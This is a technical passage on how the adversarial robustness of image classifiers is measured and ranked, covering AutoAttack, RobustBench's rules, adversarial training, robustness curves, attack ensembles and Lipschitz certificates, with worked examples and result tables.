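An image counts as broken if any attack finds a wrong label within the radius. Suppose a classifier labels all of 100 images correctly, one attack breaks 40 of them, another breaks 38, and 30 images are in both groups. Together they break

$$40 + 38 - 30 = 48$$

images, so robust accuracy is 52%. The first attack alone would have given 60%. Averaging the two attacks' results would give 61%, which is worse than ignoring the weaker attack altogether. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

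How much the second attack adds depends on how much the two attacks' successes overlap. If the 38 images it succeeded on had all been among the first attack's 40, it would have added nothing. If none had been, robust accuracy would have been 22%. The attacks' individual scores therefore aren't enough to determine how much stronger they are together.

### What AutoAttack found in published defences

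Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent defence papers, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the developers', which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

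All 13 of the large falls were in L∞. These are the L2 results in per cent, at a radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet:

| Network (accuracy without attack) | Developers' figure | Targeted FAB | AutoAttack | Fall from the developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (91.1) | 73.27 | 73.18 | 72.91 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (90.8) | 70.11 | 69.46 | 69.24 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 (88.7) | 71.6 | 67.97 | 67.68 | 3.92 |
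| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (89.1) | 67.6 | 66.74 | 66.44 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 (88.0) | 66.18 | 66.33 | 66.09 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (55.3) | 35.09 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 6.79 |

For all six networks, AutoAttack gives the same result as targeted APGD alone. The other three attacks can only add to the set of broken images, so they evidently broke none that targeted APGD had missed.

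The other attacks matter when gradients are misleading. APGD with cross-entropy left one L∞ defence with 89.48% robust accuracy, and targeted APGD cut it to zero. On k-winners-take-all, the defence with abrupt jumps in its loss, FAB failed on every image and targeted APGD left 32.34% robust accuracy. Square Attack left 20.44%, and the four attacks together left 18.50%. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any classifier. Each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one classifier.

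Square Attack was far weaker than the gradient attacks on the L2 networks. On the first network in the table, it left 83.10% robust accuracy, about ten points more than targeted APGD. Such a gap is expected when a network's gradients are informative.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and say explicitly that it isn't the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench's rules

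RobustBench began as a list of AutoAttack results. Its maintainers rerun AutoAttack on each submitted network, using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. The L2 radius is 0.5, which earlier researchers chose so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label.

The L2 ranking covers only CIFAR-10. ImageNet would be awkward to add because networks take images of different sizes, and a given L2 radius is not comparable across sizes.

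Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose input gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as those that round pixel values.
- Classifiers with any randomness, for which even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each image.

These rules exclude thermometer encoding, DiffPure and Defense-GAN respectively. The maintainers exclude such defences because no standard attack works reliably on them, so each one needs its own adaptive attack. They accept that this could discourage research on excluded methods, and they intend to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

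AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences. It averages 20 gradients at each APGD step and drops FAB, whose results lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. In each of nine L∞ tests, Croce and Hein found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, in one case 26.3% instead of 52.8%. But Croce and colleagues still exclude randomised defences from RobustBench because averaging gradients isn't always enough.

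A submission also needs a public paper and the trained network. If the developers have run AutoAttack but haven't provided the network, the maintainers will list it temporarily and mark it as unverified.

### Results that AutoAttack gets wrong

AutoAttack sometimes overstates robustness even for classifiers that meet the rules. The software therefore checks for a common sign of gradient masking, which is a black-box attack succeeding where white-box attacks failed. It prints a warning if Square Attack, run after the gradient attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or more than 20 images out of 10,000.

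The maintainers also accept results from other attacks, including adaptive ones, and rank each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. RobustBench showed these corrections in its L∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 in April 2026:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Neural ODE block added to a robust network | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD images made on the original network |
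| MeanSparse added to a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse added to a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |

The last three are additions to networks that were already robust. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their averages. Without the additions, the three networks had robust accuracies of 66.56%, 73.71% and 71.07%. Each addition raised robust accuracy by between 1.0 and 4.7 points when measured with AutoAttack, but slightly lowered it when measured with the best known attacks.

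The warning appeared for the first two defences but not for MeanSparse. The warning can only detect masking that Square Attack gets around, and the attack's 5,000 random trials are often too few for that. So a good AutoAttack result on a defence with an unusual component is weak evidence of robustness, even without a warning.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, attacks other than AutoAttack have changed measured robust accuracy very little. The MALT attack, which ranks target classes by estimated distance, lowered the top CIFAR-100 result on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

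### The top of the L2 ranking

As of May 2026, the most L2-robust network on the list that Croce and colleagues maintained had 95.54% accuracy without an attack and 84.97% robust accuracy at radius 0.5. Wang and colleagues trained this network, a WideResNet-70-16, in 2023. It is a convolutional network with 70 layers, each 16 times wider than in the basic design. A MeanSparse network ranked second with 84.33% robust accuracy, and a smaller network by Wang and colleagues ranked third with 83.68%.

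A network from 2025 does better but was not on that list. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports that the vision transformer ViT-L/2 reaches 97.00% accuracy without an attack and 86.06% under AutoAttack. ViT-L/2 cuts the image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and learns which patches to combine, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image.

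For comparison, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, trained without any defence, has 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0.00% robust accuracy.

### Training on attacked images

All the leading networks come from adversarial training, which Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call the most effective defence in practice. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

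$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the fixed-radius attack from earlier sections. Training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run a short L2 PGD attack, often about ten steps, against the network as it currently stands.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and change the parameters to lower the loss on them.
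4. Repeat with the next batch.

With ten attack steps, each parameter update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Training has to rerun the attack at every update because images that fooled the network before its parameters changed may not fool it afterward.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula (ignoring the pixel range). If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ and the weight difference between the classes is $w$, the best attack lowers the margin to $m - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The cross-entropy under attack is then

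$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_2)}\right).$$

Compare two such classifiers on one image, with a radius of 0.5:

| Classifier | Margin | Norm of $w$ | Loss without attack | Margin under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| B | 1.5 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Ordinary training favors B, which has the larger margin. Adversarial training favors A, whose decision boundary is 1.0 away from the image, compared with 0.375 for B. Deep networks have no such formula, so the PGD attack only estimates the maximum. If the attack is too weak, the network may not learn to resist stronger ones, as happened with thermometer encoding.

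Wu and colleagues use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It keeps the ordinary loss on the original image and adds a penalty if an attack can change the network's probabilities $p$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ usually buys robustness at the price of ordinary accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' L∞ tests, though, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered both, from 94.35% to 93.07% without an attack and from 71.31% to 70.69% with one.

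### Why generated images help

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training overfits to them, so the network is much less robust on new images than on those it has seen. Training on more images reduces this problem. Some developers added real photographs from outside CIFAR-10, and later developers generated new images with a diffusion model. RobustBench marks models that use extra real data because they have a clear advantage, but it doesn't count generated images as extra data.

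Wu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of generated images in training. They had 50 million of them, which Wang and colleagues had made. The test used a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, and 40 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
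| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network trained without any real photographs did almost as well as the best mixture. The result in the 0% row is unusually poor because transformers overfit small datasets more than convolutional networks do, so the gain for a WideResNet would probably be smaller.

In the L2 ranking, too, networks trained with additional images have higher robust accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 reached 74.50% with only the CIFAR-10 images and 80.53% with additional photographs. One from 2021 reached 80.42% with a million generated images instead of additional photographs, and the 2023 network reached 84.97% with 50 million generated images. Training methods also changed over those years, so the extra images account for only part of the ten-point rise.

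Larger networks helped less. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and 83.68% robust accuracy. Their WideResNet-70-16 has over seven times as many parameters (267 million), but its robust accuracy is only 1.3 points higher. Architecture seems to matter at least as much as size, since the ViT-B/2 reached 85.40% in L2 with 85 million parameters and the same number of training epochs as the larger WideResNet. Training the ViT-B/2 three times as long added another 0.46 points.

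### Progress since 2019

The best L2 results at radius 0.5 have risen as follows:

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | none | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 95.54% | 84.97% |
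| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 97.00% | 86.06% |

More than half of the total gain came in the first year. The last two steps added 2.65 and 1.09 points, and the newest entry in the May 2026 list dates from June 2024.

Part of the rise comes from better ordinary accuracy, because an image that the network mislabels without an attack can't count as robust. The gap between the two columns is the share of test images that the network labels correctly without an attack but mislabels under one. It fell from 21.6% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2025.

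The newer networks also label more unattacked images correctly than the undefended network does. But the undefended network is smaller and was trained without additional images, and it would probably have done better with the same advantages. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a network can gain L2 robustness without losing accuracy on unattacked images.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a somewhat different robust accuracy. If the true share is $p$ and the test uses $N$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

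$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 65% robust accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. About 95% of samples give an accuracy within two standard errors of the true value, so a result of 65% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true robust accuracy of 62% to 68%.

The example with 50 images shows how misleading a small sample can be. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks left 52% robust accuracy, which is lower than the 59.53% left by the complete, stronger AutoAttack on all 10,000 images. With 50 images the standard error is about 7 points, so chance easily explains the difference.

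Sampling error can't explain the 6.79-point fall in robust accuracy that Croce and Hein found on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points at 28.3% accuracy.

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times with different random seeds on the L2 network with 78.80% robust accuracy, and got the same figure to two decimal places each time. The attack's randomness made almost no difference in these runs, but the choice of images still gives a standard error of 0.4 points.

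Comparisons are more precise than single results if both attacks run on the same images. Suppose attack A leaves 65% robust accuracy on 1,000 images and attack B leaves 64%. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points, and a one-point gap would mean nothing. For the same images, the ones where the attacks agree cancel out. Only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't can affect the difference. If B alone breaks $b$ images and A alone breaks $a$, the difference is $(b-a)/N$ and its standard error is about

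$$\frac{\sqrt{a+b-(b-a)^2/N}}{N}.$$

With $b = 12$ and $a = 2$, the difference is 1.0 points and the standard error is 0.37. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. B broke ten more of the 1,000 images than A did, so comparing robust accuracy on those images requires no statistics. The standard error matters when judging whether B would also do better on new images.

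The same method works for comparing two classifiers. ViT-L/2 withstands the attack on 109 more test images than the WideResNet at the top of the May 2026 list. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 1.09 points has a standard error of 0.50, which makes it fairly convincing. If, for example, ViT-L/2 succeeded on 409 images where the WideResNet failed, and failed on 300 where the WideResNet succeeded, the standard error would be 0.27 and the lead would be very unlikely to be chance. The published totals don't include those two counts, so the sharper comparison requires running AutoAttack on both networks and keeping the result for each image.

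## Robustness curves and how much the standard test misses

RobustBench ranks L2 defences by their robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against every radius, and two classifiers can change places along it. Suppose the shortest successful changes to five images have these lengths:

- Model A: 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7
- Model B: 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5

Each curve starts at 100% and falls by 20 points for every image whose distance the radius reaches:

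| Radius | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1.3 | 0% | 20% |

At 0.5, A leads by 20 points. At 0.8, it trails by 60.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance, because an image at distance $d$ adds its share to the curve's height from 0 to $d$. The area is 0.58 for A and 0.78 for B.

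In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing single-radius results with robustness curves. They plotted the share of errors, so their curves rise as the radius grows, while the ones here fall.

### Crossings in real classifiers

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that robustness curves can cross in almost any pattern. For any two lists of radii with no radius in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust than the other at every radius on the first list and less robust at every radius on the second.

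They also found crossings in small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. The table gives robust accuracy under L∞ attacks:

| L∞ radius | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for L1 and L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

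Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest radius, third at the middle one and last at the largest. All three radii are within the range that papers commonly use for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues' L2 curves also cross several times.

A defence can also do well in a test at one radius even if it is robust to little beyond that radius. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, the curves of one defence changed slope at about the radius used in training. Risse and colleagues suspect that training had moved the decision boundaries just past that radius. Of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single radius.

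### Scoring an attack against the best of all attacks

Any measured curve depends on the attack used. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks by the curves they produce. Each attack is limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which a wrapper around the network counts. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack's code can finish but can't find a better adversarial example.

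A fixed-radius attack has to search for the smallest radius at which it succeeds. In L2, the search starts at a radius of 1, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range by binary search. It tries ten radii, which leaves about 200 passes for each.

The reference curve uses the shortest change that any attack found for each image. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the curve that attack $a$ produces and $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$ the reference curve. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $\rho(0)$ the accuracy without an attack. The attack's optimality is

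$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

It is 100% for an attack that matches the best result on every image, and 0% for one that finds no adversarial example within $\varepsilon_0$ for any correctly labelled image.

Suppose model A's distances are the smallest that any attack found, and one attack finds 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same images. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.7 and the reference area is 0.58. The attack's area is 0.61, since its 0.9 is capped at 0.7. Its optimality is (0.7 − 0.61)/(0.7 − 0.58) = 75%.

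A single very robust image can change this score a lot. If the fifth image's best distance were 2.0 and the attack had found it, the same errors on the other four images would give (2 − 0.87)/(2 − 0.84) = 97%. Robust accuracy at a given radius can therefore differ substantially even when scores are only a few points apart.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, had earlier ranked 576 attacks by a similar comparison of areas. They compared each attack's accuracy curve with the lower envelope of all the curves, which is the lowest accuracy that any single attack reached at each budget. Taking the best attack for each image instead gives a curve at least as low, and lower wherever different attacks break different images. They found that the ranking depended heavily on the dataset, the attacker's limits and whether the network was adversarially trained.

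AttackBench gives the same impression. On CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, DDN and Auto-PGD (APGD) tied for first place with an average optimality of 92.9%, but neither was best on every network. The table shows them beside two other attacks, all in per cent:

| CIFAR-10 network | DDN | APGD | ALMA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
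| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 97.9 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 96.8 |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 |

ALMA had the best score on the last network and tied for the best on the undefended one. On k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients on purpose, ALMA scored 37.6% and FAB failed almost completely. An evaluator who picked either attack for its results on ordinary networks would have greatly overestimated that defence's robustness.

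### When the code matters more than the algorithm

The lowest average L2 score on CIFAR-10 was 22.6%, for the basic iterative method as implemented in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. This attack is essentially PGD without a random start. The version in another library, Foolbox, averaged 88.3% over the same five networks. Cinà and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They attribute the 60-point gap between two versions of APGD on ImageNet (95.9% with DLR and 36.2% with cross-entropy) to the loss. Their CIFAR-10 results cast further doubt on this explanation, because the cross-entropy version averaged slightly higher there (92.9%, compared with 90.8% for DLR).

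Other failures have causes that are easier to trace. On the undefended network, Foolbox's version of the gradient-based boundary attack succeeded on 5.4% of images, but the network mislabels 5.2% without an attack. The attack averaged zero backward passes, so it evidently almost never found the misclassified image it needs to start from. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use up the budget faster because they compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, rather than the gradient of their difference in one. One library's DeepFool crashes on certain labels.

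The benchmark's scores also need checking when an attack rarely succeeds. The version of APGD in a third library, TorchAttacks, made one forward pass per image on the undefended network and succeeded only on the 5.2% of images that the network already misclassified. The formula gives this attack a score of 0%, but its published score is 66.2%.

### How close the best attack comes to the truth

An attack with an optimality of 100% did as well as the best of the others, but all of them may have missed a smaller change. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) measured this error on networks small enough for an exact solver. They ran six attacks plus random noise on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the smallest change for each image, and compared it with the true minimum. All distances were in L∞.

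The attacks overestimated distances by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A much faster set of attack settings did about as well, with averages of 4.7% and 2.0%. If L2 attacks on large networks were equally good, a 2% error would matter little, because the robust accuracy measured at a radius of 0.5 would be the true value at a radius of about 0.49.

That condition may well not hold. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and even without a defence the CIFAR-10 ones labelled only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the solver couldn't establish the exact minimum, about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Attacks may do worse on those images.

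### Choosing attacks under a query budget

If different attacks succeed on different images, an evaluator should choose attacks that complement one another. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated this choice for a fixed radius. Their method, AutoAE, starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the classifier on the most additional images per step.

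This greedy rule builds an ensemble that is guaranteed to break at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, as many images as the best possible ensemble with the same number of steps. The guarantee holds because an image counts only once, however many attacks break it, so each attack adds less as the ensemble grows. It covers only the images and the defence used to build the ensemble.

Liu, Peng and Tang built two AutoAE attack ensembles, one for L∞ and one for L2 with a radius of 0.5, and ran them on 45 defences from RobustBench. They matched or beat earlier ensembles in all but one case. But on the ten highest-ranked L∞ defences for CIFAR-10, AutoAE's estimates of robust accuracy were at most 0.09 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's.

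Scionis and colleagues extended the greedy method to whole curves. Their L2 pool contains DDN, FMN, ALMA, the primal-dual attack PDGD, and APGD_min, their minimum-norm version of APGD. Most of these can run from several random starts, and all can target each of the nine highest-ranked wrong classes. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries.

The method first records how the distance on every image shrinks as each run proceeds. It then assigns queries one increase at a time, choosing the increase that raises average optimality most per query. Suppose the ensemble's average optimality is 97.0%. Giving one attack 200 more queries would raise it to 97.6%, and giving another attack 600 more would raise it to 98.2%. The method chooses the first option because it gains 0.003 percentage points per query, compared with 0.002 for the second.

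Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. They recorded results after 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. At 12,000, the L2 ensemble uses 6,100 queries for PDGD, 3,000 for ALMA and 2,900 for APGD_min. It doesn't include DDN, although DDN tied for first place in AttackBench. Presumably the other attacks had already found most of the small changes that DDN would have.

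Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so more queries can't raise a curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can stop there, because the remaining 8,000 queries couldn't reverse the order. A new attack that worked only on the established defence could still reverse it.

### What AutoAttack missed

On the 13 networks not used to choose the ensemble, running it with 12,000 queries gave an L2 robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average. The radius was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. The largest drop was on an ImageNet network, from 20.3% to 15.5%.

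The average hides a sharp division. The next table covers all 30 networks in the study by Scionis and colleagues, grouped by the norm that adversarial training used:

| Networks | Number | Average fall in L2 robust accuracy | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 4 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L0, L1 or several norms | 4 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | 12 | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
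| ImageNet, trained for L∞ | 10 | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |

For three of the four networks trained for L2, the ensemble and AutoAttack gave identical results. For the fourth, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.1 points, or one image. AutoAttack fell short of the ensemble only on networks trained for L∞.

All four L2-trained networks were among the 17 used to choose the ensemble. This should have favoured the ensemble, so its failure to improve on AutoAttack is more convincing. Four is still a small sample, as *VanillaBench*, a 2026 study of how much accuracy robust models give up, counts 20 robust models in RobustBench's L2 list. Scionis and colleagues also included no L2-trained ImageNet networks, so their study can't show whether AutoAttack would fall short on those.

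The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack on L∞-trained networks doesn't come from using more queries. On the network whose measured robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, AutoAttack averaged only 2,204 queries per image, but it used the full 9,700 or so on each of the 203 images it failed to break. With 4,000 queries per image, the ensemble failed to break only 168 of the 1,000 images.

Scionis and colleagues don't test why L∞-trained networks are harder for AutoAttack to attack in L2. The pattern resembles the earlier case in which PGD greatly overstated the L2 robustness of an L∞-trained MNIST network.

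The ensembles did less well in the other norms. At 12,000 queries, robust accuracy on the held-out networks was 0.6 points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack in L1, and 0.2 points higher in L∞.

Every attack in the ensembles' pool uses gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could defeat them all. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

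### Ranks that depend on the radius

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten radii per network to see how much the choice of radius matters for rankings. With the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places across those radii.

Some of these changes in rank come from small differences in accuracy. At the standard radius of 0.5, 11 of the 20 networks have between 62% and 72% robust accuracy, so a change of a few points can move a network several places. At very small radii, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy without an attack.

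Some reversals are large, though. At a radius of 0.5, a network trained for L∞ had 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one trained for L1, L2 and L∞ together. At larger radii, the network trained for all three norms had the higher robust accuracy, so the ranking depends on the radius, as it does for models A and B.

### A score that needs no chosen radius

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the Defense Optimality Index, which uses the whole curve. For each image, they take the longest distance that any network in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary defence that matches the most robust network on each image. A network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve.

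Since these areas are average distances, the score is a ratio of two averages. If models A and B are the whole pool and their distances are listed in the same image order, the longest distance for each image is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, which averages 0.90. Model A scores 0.58/0.90 = 64% and model B scores 0.78/0.90 = 87%.

A network's score depends on which other networks are in the pool. Adding a third network with a distance of 1.0 on the first image would raise the average of the longest distances to at least 1.04, which would lower A's score to at most 56% and B's to at most 75%. But every network's area is divided by the same number, so ranking by this score is the same as ranking by average distance, and a new defence can't change the order of the others.

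That makes the ranking stable, but we still have to decide which radii matter. Average distance weights all radii equally, including ones so large that the change might alter what the image shows. Model B scores higher, but an attacker can make it misclassify two of its five images with changes of 0.2 or less, so someone worried about small changes should prefer Model A.

The choice changes the L2 rankings for CIFAR-10. A network trained for L1 ranks 14th at a radius of 0.5 but third by the new score. The network trained for several norms scores 60.4%, slightly above the L∞-trained network's 59.5%, although it was 12 points behind that network at 0.5. The same L2-trained network ranks first by both measures.

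### Robustness in one norm and another

A ranking of classifiers by L2 robustness needn't hold in L∞, as a linear example shows. If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ and the weight difference between the two classes is $w$, the L2 distance to an error is $m/\|w\|_2$ and the L∞ distance is $m/\|w\|_1$. With a margin of 1, a weight difference of (2, 0, 0, 0) gives a distance of 0.5 in both norms. Spreading the weight over four pixels, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), leaves the L2 distance at 0.5 but halves the L∞ distance to 0.25.

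Göpfert and colleagues showed that for any one linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses its robustness curve. With a curved decision boundary, the shape of the robustness curve can change too. In their example, the points all lie at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the classifier fails on all of them at the same L2 radius, but at different radii in L1 and L∞.

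Scionis and colleagues' scores show how far rankings diverge in practice. These are the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network trained for | Rank in L0 | Rank in L1 | Rank in L2 | Rank in L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each network trained for a single norm ranks first in that norm. The L1-trained and L2-trained networks also do well in each other's norm, while the best L∞ network ranks in the bottom half in every other norm. Training for three norms at once gave good results in L0 and L1 but not in L∞.

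Architecture and training data differ among these networks, so the norm isn't the only cause. Two ResNet-18 networks from the same developers allow a closer comparison. The one trained for L2 ranks first in L2 and 12th in L∞, and the one trained for L∞ ranks 13th in L2 and ninth in L∞.

On ImageNet, three networks from a single study ranked in the top four in every norm. However, all ten ImageNet networks were trained for L∞, so none had the advantage of training for L2.

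## Certificates that no attack exists within the radius

An attack can show that an image has an adversarial example within the radius, and a certificate can prove that it has none. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof covers the whole ball, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

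Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack causes it to mislabel 300 of those, and proofs show that no attack within the radius can succeed on another 450. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. The other 150 correctly labeled images are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same. A misclassified image can also have a large certified radius, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

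Exact solvers can compute the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but only for small networks. Certificates for large networks guarantee a radius shorter than the true distance, and the ones that scale best were developed for L2. This norm is convenient for Lipschitz networks because rotating a vector doesn't change its L2 length, and for randomized smoothing because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction.

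### Limiting how fast the logits can change

A network's logit vector is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the logits by more than $L$ times that distance:

$$\|Z(x+\delta) - Z(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The margin against class $k$ is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the margin can change by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. An attack has to bring some margin down to zero. If $m$ is the margin against the runner-up, no change shorter than

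$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can succeed.

With $L = 1$, a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.42. In the worst case the correct logit falls by 0.3 and the runner-up rises by 0.3, which moves the logit vector by $\sqrt{0.09+0.09} \approx 0.42$. The certified radius is just over 108/255, the largest of the three radii (36/255, 72/255 and 108/255) that papers on Lipschitz networks usually report for CIFAR-10. One forward pass gives the margin, so certifying an image takes no more computation than classifying it.

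Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Developers therefore usually fix $L$ at 1 and train the network to produce large margins.

### Why the layers should preserve length

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is over 3,000, and the certified radius is too small to be useful.

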